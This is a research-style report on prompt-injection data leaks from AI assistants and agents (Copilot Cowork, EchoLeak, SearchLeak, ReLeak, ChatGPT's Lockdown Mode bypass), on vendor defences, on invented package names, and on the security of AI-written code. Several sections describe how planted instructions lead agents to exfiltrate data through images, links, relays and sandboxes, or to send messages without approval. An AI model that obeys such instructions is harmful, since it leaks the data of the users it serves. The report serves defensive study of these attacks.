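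The risk grew as people began to talk to agents through messaging apps. *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, by the security firm PromptArmor, uses the example of OpenClaw, an agent that people can message through Telegram. Telegram's link previews were on by default, so a malicious link could leak data as soon as the agent replied. PromptArmor published a setting that turns the previews off, and found that its test data then no longer leaked.

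A preview leaks the data without the user having to click the link, and the user may never learn that a request went out. The agent's developer writes the software that posts the link, but the messaging company decides whether to fetch it, often with its own program, such as Slackbot. Rules in the user's browser don't affect requests made by such a program. PromptArmor therefore argues that messaging companies should offer controls over previews, perhaps for each chat, and that agent developers should use them.

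Something similar can happen with email and workplace chat. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is an agent that drafts documents, sends email and posts messages in Teams, the company's chat app. According to PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026), the agent runs entirely in a sandboxed cloud environment, but with the user's permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, it would ask before taking sensitive actions such as sending an email. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (May 2026) reports that the agent sent messages addressed to the user without approval.

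Users are entitled to see their own data, but that exception also meant the data could reach someone else. The messages could include images from outside sites, and the app requested those images when the user opened a message. Cowork's record of the task did not show the message's content, so a user who checked the record would have seen nothing suspicious.

In practice, the attack is close to zero-click. The victim has to open a message but doesn't have to follow a link, and people open messages from their own assistant.

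PromptArmor presented the case as a risk in the system's overall design, where each part does what its makers intended. It advised companies to limit which files the agent can reach and to restrict downloads of sensitive ones, which reduces what an attacker could steal. More generally, an approval rule based on the recipient is incomplete if the recipient's app will load images from anywhere.

### What a vulnerability report can prove

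This kind of leak happens when the model writes a harmful address and the app then requests it. The model may write the address on some attempts and refuse on others, whereas ordinary software behaves the same way each time. A report of one successful demonstration is therefore strong evidence that a particular version of an app will fetch whatever address the model writes, but weak evidence of how often an attacker could get the model to write a harmful one.

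The Copilot Cowork attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, which supports the claim that it often works, but little more. An attack with a 55% success rate would still succeed in all five trials about one time in twenty. The trials also used only one set of instructions, which the researchers had written for the test, in an account they controlled.

Researchers can measure the model's part separately. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) describes a test that plants instructions in the material an agent reads and then scores the agent's report. The test counts the attack as half successful if the agent reproduces the planted image or link but doesn't fill in the user's details. This distinction is useful because an address without private data in it leaks very little. Repeating such a test many times would show how often the agent follows the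 planted instructions.

Reports are also a poor guide to which products are safest. Researchers tend to test well-known products and publish the attacks that worked, so a product with no reports may be well built or may never have been tested. Rehberger's list of eleven contains only his own discoveries. In August 2025 he published about one report a day on different AI tools, so a chart of reported flaws would show a peak that month even if the tools had not become any worse.

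Public databases don't solve this. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined security advisories on GitHub, the code-sharing site. The advisories' standard fields did not record whether a flaw involved a language model, so the researchers had to read and label a random sample of 100 themselves. Companies also disagree about what counts as a flaw. In Willison's collection, one company closed a whole set of reports as informational and another classed a report as intended behaviour, so a count based on vendors' advisories would miss these reports.

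Many of the reports come from firms with something to sell. PromptArmor's post on Copilot Cowork ends with an advertisement for its monitoring service, and its guide to securing the product ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. This is a good reason to be sceptical of words like "severe" and of predictions, but a weaker reason to doubt that the leaks exist. Anyone with the product could check the claim, and a vendor that issues a fix has usually confirmed it against its own interest. The fixes for Bing Chat, GitHub Copilot Chat, GitLab Duo and Salesforce are better evidence than the original reports.

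### Looking for real attacks

Researchers have looked for criminals using these methods, mostly by searching the web for planted instructions. Google published the largest of these searches in April 2026. The search used Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. A program first looked for common phrases from prompt injections. Most of its matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection, so Google's Gemini model judged whether each one was suspicious and people checked the results.

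Google found many pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and notices telling AI agents to stay away. Only a few of the instructions tried to steal data. These were crude, and Google's example was a website owner's experiment. Google did not find significant use of the data-stealing methods researchers published in 2025. Malicious instructions of all types rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no underlying count, so it is hard to tell how significant the rise is.

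Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, drew a more alarming conclusion in March 2026, when it wrote that attackers were actively using prompt injection as a weapon, but its evidence is milder. Of the twelve cases it describes, one aimed to extract sensitive information, using a visible line in the footer of a personal website. Unit 42 rated that case critical because it graded cases by what the author seemed to want. It had little information on which attempts succeeded. The most common aim across its data, at 28.6%, was to make an AI produce irrelevant output.

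Forcepoint found ten more sets of live instructions on websites, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* from April 2026. Some aimed at theft or destruction, and several seemed fairly innocuous. Finding an instruction on a page doesn't show that an agent read it, obeyed it or leaked anything.

None of these searches found a confirmed victim whose data a criminal had taken through a displayed image or link. The firms that found the latest flaws haven't reported one either. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three zero-click leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft had fixed all three by mid-November 2026, and the researchers knew of no real attacks that used them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

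The lack of reported cases is some evidence that such thefts have been rare. Criminals have easier ways to steal data, and until recently AI systems often failed to carry out an attacker's instructions reliably. But the searches covered only public web pages, and Google's left out most social media. Many of the demonstrated attacks arrive in private emails, shared files and enquiry forms, where a web search can't find them.

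A successful leak would also be easy to miss. The user sees a normal answer, perhaps with a broken image, and the company's network records one more image request among the thousands its apps make every day. The attacker's server has the clearest record of the theft. The lack of confirmed victims is therefore better evidence against large, careless campaigns, which somebody would probably have noticed, than against a few careful thefts from chosen companies.

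## Product fixes for leaking links and images, and how they have held up

Vendors have usually fixed these leaks without waiting for a confirmed victim. Some fixes, such as removing images or restricting which sites a browser may contact, make certain requests impossible. Others only warn users before they make a request. Researchers have returned to the same products year after year, so there is now evidence of how well the fixes have held up.

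### Removing images and limiting where they come from

The bluntest fix is to stop displaying images. Data leaks through the request sent to load an image, so an app that never loads images can't leak data this way, whatever the model writes.

The effectiveness of removing links and images depends on where the developer does it. If the display software has no code for loading images, no image in an answer can trigger a request. A developer can instead run a filter that deletes images and links from the answer before the display software receives it. That works only if the filter and the display software parse every answer in the same way. Markdown offers several ways to write the same link, and if the filter misses one, the display software will turn it into a working link. Chat apps also show an answer while the model is still writing it, so a filter that waits for the finished answer may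 run too late.

Removing all images also removes the charts, maps and photographs that users want. A Content Security Policy, the fix that Bing Chat adopted in 2023, lets a developer keep some of them. The web server sends the policy with the page, and the policy lists the allowed sites for each type of material, such as images or scripts. Before requesting an image, the browser compares its address with the list and sends nothing if the site isn't there. The browser checks every image on the page this way, so the developer doesn't have to guess how an attacker might write the address.

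Only the browser enforces a policy, and only on the page it was set for, so a phone app that displays answers with its own software needs a separate check.

The list in the policy is an allow-list, which names the permitted sites and blocks all others. It guarantees that the browser contacts only those sites. The developer needs a stronger guarantee, that the data reaches only those sites, but a permitted site may pass a request on. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives the example of redirects, where a link to a trusted site immediately forwards the visitor somewhere else. Some trusted sites will also fetch any address a visitor gives them, for instance to make a preview or analyse a picture. The attacker then gets the data even though the browser has contacted only a permitted site.

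A shorter list of allowed sites contains fewer that can act as relays, but it blocks more of the web. OpenAI worried that strict lists would cause frequent false alarms, which would train people to click through warnings without thinking.

### Checking the exact address

OpenAI therefore checks the whole address, not just the site. It reasons that an address that is already public, independently of anyone's conversation, is much less likely to contain a particular user's private data. To steal a password through an address, an attacker needs the model to write a new address containing the password, and that address won't already be public.

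OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that explores public web pages and records the addresses it finds in an index, as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If it did, the index could include an address that contains a user's secret. When ChatGPT is about to load a page or an image automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the index. If the address is there, ChatGPT loads it. Otherwise, the system either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

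The warning states that the system could not verify the link and that the link may share data from the conversation with another site. It also displays the address, which the user would otherwise not see in a one-click leak. The warning alone guarantees little, because it turns a leak that needs no click into one that does, and people may ignore it.

Even when the check works perfectly, a small leak remains because the agent can still choose which permitted address to load, and any choice carries information. If an attacker could tell 1,024 permitted addresses apart, each choice would carry at most 10 bits, compared with up to 1,600 bits for the address in the Bing Chat demonstration.

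Rehberger, who had reported the image leak to OpenAI almost three years earlier, discussed the new check in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. He called it "a significant improvement" but did not consider the problem solved, and he said OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges the remaining leak. To reduce the leak further, he suggested stopping an agent from visiting the same address repeatedly in one session.

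According to Rehberger, this protection spread slowly. OpenAI added its first check on addresses in December 2023 but did not explain how it decided which ones were safe. Rehberger found ways around the check and found that OpenAI had not built it into the ChatGPT apps for Mac and iPhone. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025. Rehberger expects uneven adoption to remain a risk, since a developer at OpenAI who doesn't know about the check may build a feature without it.

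*Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) predicted a "cat and mouse game" for as long as ChatGPT could open arbitrary addresses. The paper's most direct remedy was to remove that ability. OpenAI's check removes most of it when no user is involved, and leaves the rest to the user's judgement.

OpenAI says the check is meant to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address it requests, but that it doesn't guarantee the page at that address is truthful or free of hostile instructions.

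### Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025–2026

Microsoft's office assistant is a good test of how well fixes last, because researchers have repeatedly broken into it and Microsoft has repaired it each time. It reads a company's email, meetings and files with the permissions of the employee using it. Microsoft had given it a prompt injection detector, a link filter and a Content Security Policy before the first of these flaws became known.

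| Flaw | Made public | What the victim had to do | Controls that failed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | 11 June 2025 | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Injection detector, link filter, allow-list | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | 15 June 2026 | Click one link | Treatment of search queries, output cleaning, allow-list | By 15 June 2026 |
| ReLeak, through images | 3 December 2026 | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Injection detector, limits on outside image requests | 15 November 2026 |
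| ReLeak, through generated files | 3 December 2026 | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Injection detector, background handling of files | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, through running code | 3 December 2026 | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Injection detector, network isolation of the sandbox | 17 September 2026 |

The security firm Aim Security found the EchoLeak attack on Copilot and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the attack in *EchoLeak*. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, its search could pick up the email along with the company's documents. Copilot would then follow the instructions and write an answer containing an image, with confidential data in the image's address.

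Three controls should have prevented this. The detector missed the email because it read like a normal request to a colleague. The filter caught one form of Markdown link but not another. The Content Security Policy blocked images from unknown sites but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, so the browser contacted Microsoft's server, which then contacted the attacker's.

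Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its servers, so customers had nothing to install. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the previously overlooked type of link from outside material. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts. This restores the separation between strangers' text and company data, but an assistant that ignores outside email can't help with a client's message.

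Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, accurately described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Its novelty was the number of defences it got past. Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling it the first known case of a prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a live product. The theft was a researcher's demonstration, Microsoft found no evidence of real attacks, and Rehberger had demonstrated an image leak in Bing Chat two years earlier.

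SearchLeak, an attack that the security firm Varonis found, started with a link to a genuine Microsoft address. A link to Copilot's search page can contain a search query, and Copilot treated the query as instructions. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes two further weaknesses. Microsoft neutralised images in Copilot's answers only once an answer was complete, after the browser had already requested them. The policy blocked images from unknown sites but permitted Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which could fetch an image from another address to analyse it. SearchLeak used Bing to get around the policy, as EchoLeak had used the Teams service.

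Microsoft again made the fix on its own systems, and The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports no evidence of malicious use. Varonis advised developers to sanitize each answer as it is displayed and to review their allow-lists, reasoning that data could leak through any permitted site that fetches user-supplied URLs. This advice is more useful than a ban on one Teams or Bing function because it also covers other sites that could later be used to relay data.

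The team that found EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, also found the ReLeak flaws. In the image version, Bing again passed data to an outside server. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, compares this route with SearchLeak's and points out that, unlike SearchLeak, the new attack didn't need a click. The team reported its three findings between 29 July and 20 August 2026, at least six weeks after Varonis announced that SearchLeak was fixed.

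Microsoft's fix stopped the SearchLeak attack but left at least one route through Bing open. SearchLeak depended on three weaknesses in a row, so repairing any one of them would stop it, and the other two could remain for someone to combine with something new. A patch that stops a reported attack is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. This holds even though public accounts don't specify which weaknesses Microsoft repaired or whether ReLeak used the same Bing function.

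The file version of ReLeak leaked data through documents that Copilot saves, rather than through the chat window. An injected instruction could make Copilot put a link containing confidential data into one of these documents. Microsoft's servers process stored documents in the background, and in the researchers' tests these servers sent the data out between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. A Content Security Policy doesn't help here, because no browser makes the request. Requests from a vendor's servers can also be missing from the customer's own monitoring, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out about a similar leak in another product.

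The remaining ReLeak flaw was in the sandbox where Copilot can run code. Microsoft documents this sandbox as having no network traffic in or out, but the researchers got data out of it directly. Microsoft fixed this flaw first, between 28 and 50 days after the report. The image flaw took between 87 and 109 days.

In *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, Faisal (2026) reports that all three versions got past Microsoft's injection detector. The researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. That seems fair for the detector, which has to judge what a piece of text means and which attackers can keep evading by rewording their text.

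Severity scores don't show whether the problem is getting better or worse. On the usual 0-to-10 scale, CVSS, Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3, but its score in the US government's vulnerability database was 7.5. SearchLeak scored only 6.5 because it needed a click, although Microsoft also labelled it critical. The score for the code flaw in ReLeak rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review, and the public scores for the other two were still unconfirmed in early December.

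### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI has gone further than Microsoft in letting users switch features off. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode in February for enterprise plans and similar accounts, and it began reaching personal accounts in June. OpenAI describes the mode as deterministic, meaning that the software disables certain features outright, so their safety doesn't depend on whether the model recognizes an attack.

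In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages. It may not show images in ordinary answers and can't fetch them from the web. Users lose Deep Research, which compiles long reports from online sources, and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks by itself. ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, and users can't give network access to code written in Canvas, its editing workspace.

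Reading stored copies protects better than the public-address check. A site's owner can see which live pages an agent requests but not which stored copies it reads, so the agent can no longer leak even a little information through its choice of address. The drawback is that search results may be out of date or missing.

Data can still leak by other routes. OpenAI says on its *Lockdown Mode* help page that the setting does not change network access in Codex, its coding agent. In managed workspaces, administrators decide which connected apps remain available. OpenAI advises them not to let an app write or post anything unless they are sure an attacker could not see the result. It does not guarantee that data can't leak, and lists connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks.

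Lockdown Mode also doesn't keep ChatGPT from reading hostile instructions in a stored web page or an uploaded file. OpenAI states that these "could still affect the behavior or accuracy of a response". In the mailbox example, the summary could still wrongly list the lunch as being on Friday. The setting controls where data can go, which software can check without understanding the answer.

In September 2026 OpenAI fixed a flaw that undermined even that part. ChatGPT can write HTML, the code of web pages, and preview the page inside the app. The preview runs in its own sandbox, which keeps the page away from the app's data and stops it from contacting other sites without the user's consent. The security company Check Point found a gap in how the preview handled pop-up windows. Content could open outside the preview's restrictions, and so outside the protection of Lockdown Mode.

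The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that a flaw in ChatGPT's preview component could have leaked chats from the desktop app without a click. An attacker could also have used the preview window to show a fake update and persuade the victim to install malware. OpenAI released its fix on 18 September, and the details became public in early November, a week after another firm disclosed a separate flaw in the same component.

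The weak point here was the HTML preview, not the model's behaviour. Lockdown Mode had blocked the routes for leaking data that OpenAI listed, but HTML previews do not appear on the help page's list of disabled features. The preview relied on its own sandbox, so a mistake in that sandbox left a gap in Lockdown Mode. Eli Smadja, Check Point's head of research, concluded that security controls for AI are only as strong as the application around them.

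Before September, Lockdown Mode still protected users from leaks through live browsing, and an attacker needed a specific bug in a specific component. But "deterministic" describes how the switches work, and users could easily take it as a promise about the whole app.

### Can these leaks be closed for good?

There is a good case that developers can close this channel but have done so unevenly. This type of leak needs software to send a request, and the vendor controls much of that software. Every failure described above also had a specific cause that engineers could find and fix, such as a filter that ran too late. Varonis notes that server relays like Bing's have been a known type of bug for more than a decade. ChatGPT's phone and desktop apps lacked a check that OpenAI had already built.

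The more pessimistic reading is that every new way to display or process an answer reopens the channel. Faisal argues that as Copilot gained the ability to render images, write files and run code, each ability created a new way for data to leak. A developer can list every way an app currently contacts the internet, but the list will be out of date when the next feature ships.

The cases divide between the two readings. Excluding the sandbox failure in ReLeak, there are four leaks in Copilot and one in ChatGPT. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the image version of ReLeak all used an ordinary image in an answer and a Microsoft service as a relay. Images were already the problem in Bing Chat in 2023, so these three leaks can't be blamed on new features. The leaks through generated documents and the HTML preview fit the pessimistic reading better, since both involve output beyond a plain chat answer.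 Five cases are too few to estimate how common each cause is, especially as researchers chose where to look, but they suggest that repeating old mistakes has mattered at least as much as adding new features.

The two readings also lead to different remedies. If the problem is uneven engineering, a vendor should apply its existing fixes to every app and server. But if features keep reopening the channel, the vendor needs a rule that applies to new features automatically. It could, for example, send every outgoing request, including those from its own servers, through a single checkpoint, so that a feature would be checked even if its developers had never heard of image leaks. Lockdown Mode partly does this, but the preview flaw shows that a single component with its own route to the internet can bypass it.

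The fixes have at least made attacks harder. In 2023, Bing Chat would load an image from any site, whereas EchoLeak had to defeat three controls and SearchLeak needed all three of the weaknesses it exploited. Rehberger also says that attacks on ChatGPT have become more complex. But complexity may protect less than it used to. The ReLeak researchers used AI agents to generate test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt, which is the tedious work that long chains of weaknesses require. Defenders can use the same agents, and vendors have the advantage of seeing their own code.

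The same two research teams keep returning to Copilot, so a steady supply of new reports doesn't show that it is getting less safe. Varonis also found flaws called Reprompt and CoSnitch in the separate consumer version. Microsoft patched Reprompt and, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*, CoSnitch. Nobody outside Microsoft can count the attacks that its controls blocked.

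The channel probably stays partly open mainly because removing images, links and live browsing from every product would leave most users worse off. OpenAI itself calls Lockdown Mode unnecessary for most people and lets users switch it off for a single chat. Smaller fixes also make products less useful. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic closed the July leak in Claude's web-fetching tool by stopping it from following links found in the pages it fetched. That makes the tool safer but worse at research, which often depends on following links.

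How much a product loses by restricting links and images depends on what it is for. An assistant that summarises a mailbox doesn't need images from outside sites and can cite emails by name, so its developer can close this channel almost completely with little loss of usefulness. A research or shopping assistant has to load current pages, show pictures and link to places it has never visited before. For these products, the exact-address check is a sensible compromise, as long as the vendor applies it everywhere and users understand that a little information can still leak.

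## Security reports and code measurements: output that other software runs

Leaks through links and images happen because an app acts on an address the model wrote. Other programs may go further and run the model's text as a terminal command, send it to a database as a query, or load it as part of a web page. The text then runs with that program's privileges, so an agent with no tools of its own can still cause a database to delete its records.

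### Text that a program mistakes for a command

The security foundation OWASP defines this fault in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* as passing a model's output to other software without properly checking or cleaning it first. Anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, so OWASP compares the fault to giving users indirect access to extra functions. Prompt injection can extend that access to outsiders.

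Suppose the ticketing system in the mailbox example stores each summary by pasting it into a database query. A stranger could then carry out an ordinary SQL injection through the assistant, by sending an email that leads it to write a summary containing database commands. The database receives the query and the summary as a single piece of text, so it runs the stranger's commands too.

Other software that receives a model's text has the same weakness. If a program passes the text to a system shell, which runs typed commands, an attacker may be able to run any program on the server. If a website displays the text without first removing or disabling any code in it, a visitor's browser may run a script hidden there. ChatGPT's HTML preview had a closely related flaw.

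The standard remedies fix in advance how software can interpret the text. Escaping does this for web pages by replacing each less-than sign, which opens a tag in HTML, with a code that makes the browser display the sign. A script in the text then appears on the page instead of running.

A parameterised query does the same for databases. The programmer writes the command with a gap in it, and the database interprets the command before filling the gap with the model's text. The database can then only store the text, whatever it contains. For terminal commands, a program can start one fixed command and pass the model's text as a separate argument, without using a shell.

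Validating output against a schema, a description of the permitted format, also restricts the content. The ticketing system could accept only forms that name one of twelve rooms and a date in the next thirty days. That leaves 360 possible forms, so each one carries at most about 8.5 bits of information.

None of these remedies depends on detecting an attack, because a stored value cannot become a command, however it is worded. David C's comparison with SQL injection is therefore more encouraging for this software than it was for the model itself.

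The remedies fail if a programmer forgets one or picks the wrong one. Text that is safe on a web page may be unsafe in a query, so OWASP recommends choosing the encoding based on where the text is going. The remedies also don't catch a value that is well-formed but false. Friday is a valid date, so the ticketing system would still cancel Thursday's room.

OWASP also describes a chat feature that turns users' requests into database queries. If someone asks it to delete every table and nobody checks the query, the database deletes them. Parameterised queries offer little protection here, because the model writes the whole command and the product is supposed to run it. The developer can instead give the feature a read-only database account.

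The receiving program can limit the damage from general-purpose code in a similar way, by running the model's code in a second sandbox with few files and no network access. Nobody has to understand the code, but the sandbox has to work, and Copilot's failed in the ReLeak case. Most code also eventually leaves the sandbox, because people write software to use it on real data.

### Package names that models invent

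Most programs rely on packages, which are pieces of code that other people have published. Python programmers usually install them from a registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from npm. Anyone can upload a package to either, and installing one can run its code immediately.

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register the invented name and upload malicious code under it, and the next developer who follows the same recommendation will install that code. The attacker never has to contact the model or the victim. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with naming this attack "slopsquatting".

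The largest early measurement is *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They tested 16 models, including GPT-4 and open models such as CodeLlama, on Python and JavaScript. Half of the prompts came from questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

The models generated 576,000 code samples that named 2.23 million packages, 19.7% of which did not exist. There were 205,474 distinct names among the nonexistent packages. For commercial models, 5.2% of the packages named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

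An attacker needs invented package names that models repeat. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each of them ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none of them for 39%. Many of these names are therefore predictable, and an attacker can collect them by asking the models ordinary programming questions.

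The 19.7% figure isn't the share of AI-written programs that would try to install a nonexistent package. Only 7% of the models' outputs contained an install command, so the researchers also asked each model to list the packages that its code or the task required, as a developer might well do.

Those models are now old. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, and collected 199,840 answers. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names were invented, and 2.2–3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name. The open model in the group did no worse than the others. Churilov took the names directly from the code and install commands, so the comparison with 2024 is approximate.

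All five models invented the same 104 names. An attacker who registered one could reach users of several AI companies at once, although registry rules prevent outsiders from registering some of them.

It is hard to measure how often models invent package names. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.6–6.1%, partly because they counted correct import statements as inventions when the module's name differed from the package's. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found an average rate of 24.7% in Python for eight models, some of them very small. Counting Python's built-in modules as inventions would have raised that figure to 32.3%.

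That paper also found that letting the models retrieve reference material cut the rate to 11.5%. A sandbox without network access can therefore make this problem worse, because the agent can't look up whether a package exists.

### Attacks that use invented names

Churilov also found that 25 of 2,282 invented names had been registered within about six months. One of those packages carried malware, which npm removed. The number of attacks is uncertain because Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others, and because researchers register such names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had hosted malware in the past.

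Churilov's list of names that all five models invent was accidentally public for six months, which allowed a small test of whether publishing the names helps attackers. People didn't register those names noticeably faster than comparable unpublished ones, but the groups were so small that the test could have detected only a large rise in the registration rate, from about 1% to about 10%.

Package names invented by coding agents have reached real projects. Yam News's *幽靈依賴* (2026) reports that Charlie Eriksen of the firm Aikido Security registered "react-codeshift", a name that agents kept writing by blending two real package names, and that 237 repositories on GitHub downloaded the package within weeks.

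In August 2026 researchers tested package names taken from documentation. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that they found references to unclaimed packages on 120 domains, in files that websites publish for AI agents to read. They registered one of these packages, and a Fortune 500 company's coding agent contacted their server in less than an hour, according to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026). In this case the agents had installed the package themselves, so stricter limits on network access would have helped.

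Criminals may already be using this method. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, describes a campaign in which attackers uploaded nearly 800 malicious packages to npm in 48 hours, with names like those a model might invent. Plausible names can also fool people, so the names alone don't show that a model ever suggested them. The best-documented cases remain researchers' experiments and the one malicious registration that Churilov found.

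One defence is to check each package name against the registry, and *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring names while the model is still writing. But as Spracklen and colleagues point out, a name's presence in the registry proves little, since an attacker may have put it there. The registry check therefore fails when the developer needs it most. An allow-list of packages that the company has already vetted avoids this problem, but developers have to wait whenever they need a new package.

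### How often AI-written code has security flaws

Code that uses only genuine packages and does everything the developer asked can still be dangerous. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document importer that handles ordinary archives correctly but lets a specially made one write files outside the intended folder. The developer's tests pass, and nothing goes wrong until an attacker sends such an archive.

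Wu and colleagues took 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. For each one, they removed the code around the flaw and asked an agent to write it again at three scales: a function, a whole file and a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do but didn't mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack still succeeded.

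Six agents produced working code for 73.6–91.3% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of code that was both working and secure, at only 25.1% of tasks, and the others ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. Members of Alibaba's Qwen team co-wrote the paper and used their own model to help write the tests, but that model ranked in the middle of the group.

A careful agent can still miss a security flaw. In one attempt, Kimi K3 rebuilt a service that imports uploaded files, wrote 33 checks and fixed a bug they revealed. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. The file reader it had chosen would, by default, let an uploaded file decide which kinds of program object to create.

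The agents did best on memory safety, where they secured 34.3% of the tasks. The defence there is usually a local check that is part of writing good code, such as making sure that data fits in the space reserved for it. They secured only 0.7% of the tasks where the code had to withhold sensitive information. Rules about who may see which data come from the organisation, and nobody had told the agents those rules, which even a better coder might not have guessed.

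Other tests give very different rates. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), the agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote working and secure code in 86.7% of attempts at 48 tasks. In a 2025 test cited in *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), 45% of samples failed security checks. Differences between the tasks probably explain this at least as much as differences between the models. Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities that were in large projects and took changes to many lines to fix, so their 25.1% is a poor estimate for everyday code.

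Coding agents also write less secure code when similar code in the project is insecure. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents 20 programming tasks in real C and C++ projects. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project followed a secure pattern. When it didn't, the share of secure results was lower for all five models, by 35.4 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 91% to 42%.

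The effect was much smaller when the neighbouring code belonged to separate applications that the agent didn't need. Across 96 such tasks, insecure neighbours lowered the share of working, secure results by 3.4 percentage points compared with having no neighbours. Agents seem to copy flaws mainly when the job requires them to follow the existing code, which is common in real projects. In those cases, an old flaw can spread without anyone attacking the agent.

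### Comparisons with human programmers

A low score on this benchmark doesn't show that agents write worse code than people do. Wu and colleagues did not give the same tasks to people. The benchmark's vulnerabilities come from real projects, so the original developers also wrote insecure code there.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares 787,562 functions that people wrote in open-source projects with versions that three groups of models each wrote from the functions' descriptions. A scanner then looked for patterns associated with security flaws. The table gives the share of functions in which it found at least one.

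| Language | Human code | OpenAI models | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

The models did worse than people in Python and Java. In C the totals were similar, but human code had the most high-severity findings (13,565, compared with 5,941 to 11,491 for the models), mostly because of mistakes in handling memory. Qwen's figure for C is low partly because 16% of its answers were empty or too badly formed for the scanner to read.

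Most of these models are old, and they saw only a description of each function, not the surrounding project. Improta and colleagues also tested the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks chosen because they tend to produce problems. The scanner flagged security issues in about a third of its answers, but that rate can't be compared with those in the table because the tasks were harder.

Two studies of real projects had opposite results. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined changes that agents and people proposed to popular GitHub projects between December 2024 and July 2025. A suspicious pattern, such as a password written into the code, appeared in 2.9% of the agents' changes and 4.6% of the people's. The rate for Claude Code was 9.5%, although its changes were far larger than the others.

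*SWE-chat* (2026) analysed the work of developers who had agreed to share their coding-agent sessions. When the agent wrote nearly all the code, a scanner found 0.47 new flaws per thousand lines. The rate was 0.12 when people wrote the code themselves and 0.15 when they shared the work with the agent.

Both results can be right, since Kraishan studied well-known projects and searched for only eight kinds of pattern. Developers also choose when to hand all the work to an agent, and those who do may be less experienced, check less or build different things. The low rate for shared work in *SWE-chat* suggests that how people use an agent matters as much as whether they use one, but it doesn't prove that their involvement prevented the flaws.

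All three comparisons count patterns that a program can recognise, and many of those are harmless in context. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that AI-written code is less secure than human code. The difference varies with the language, the product and the way people work. Even if the rates were equal, companies would have more flaws in total if agents led them to produce more code.

### Catching flaws in code that is meant to run

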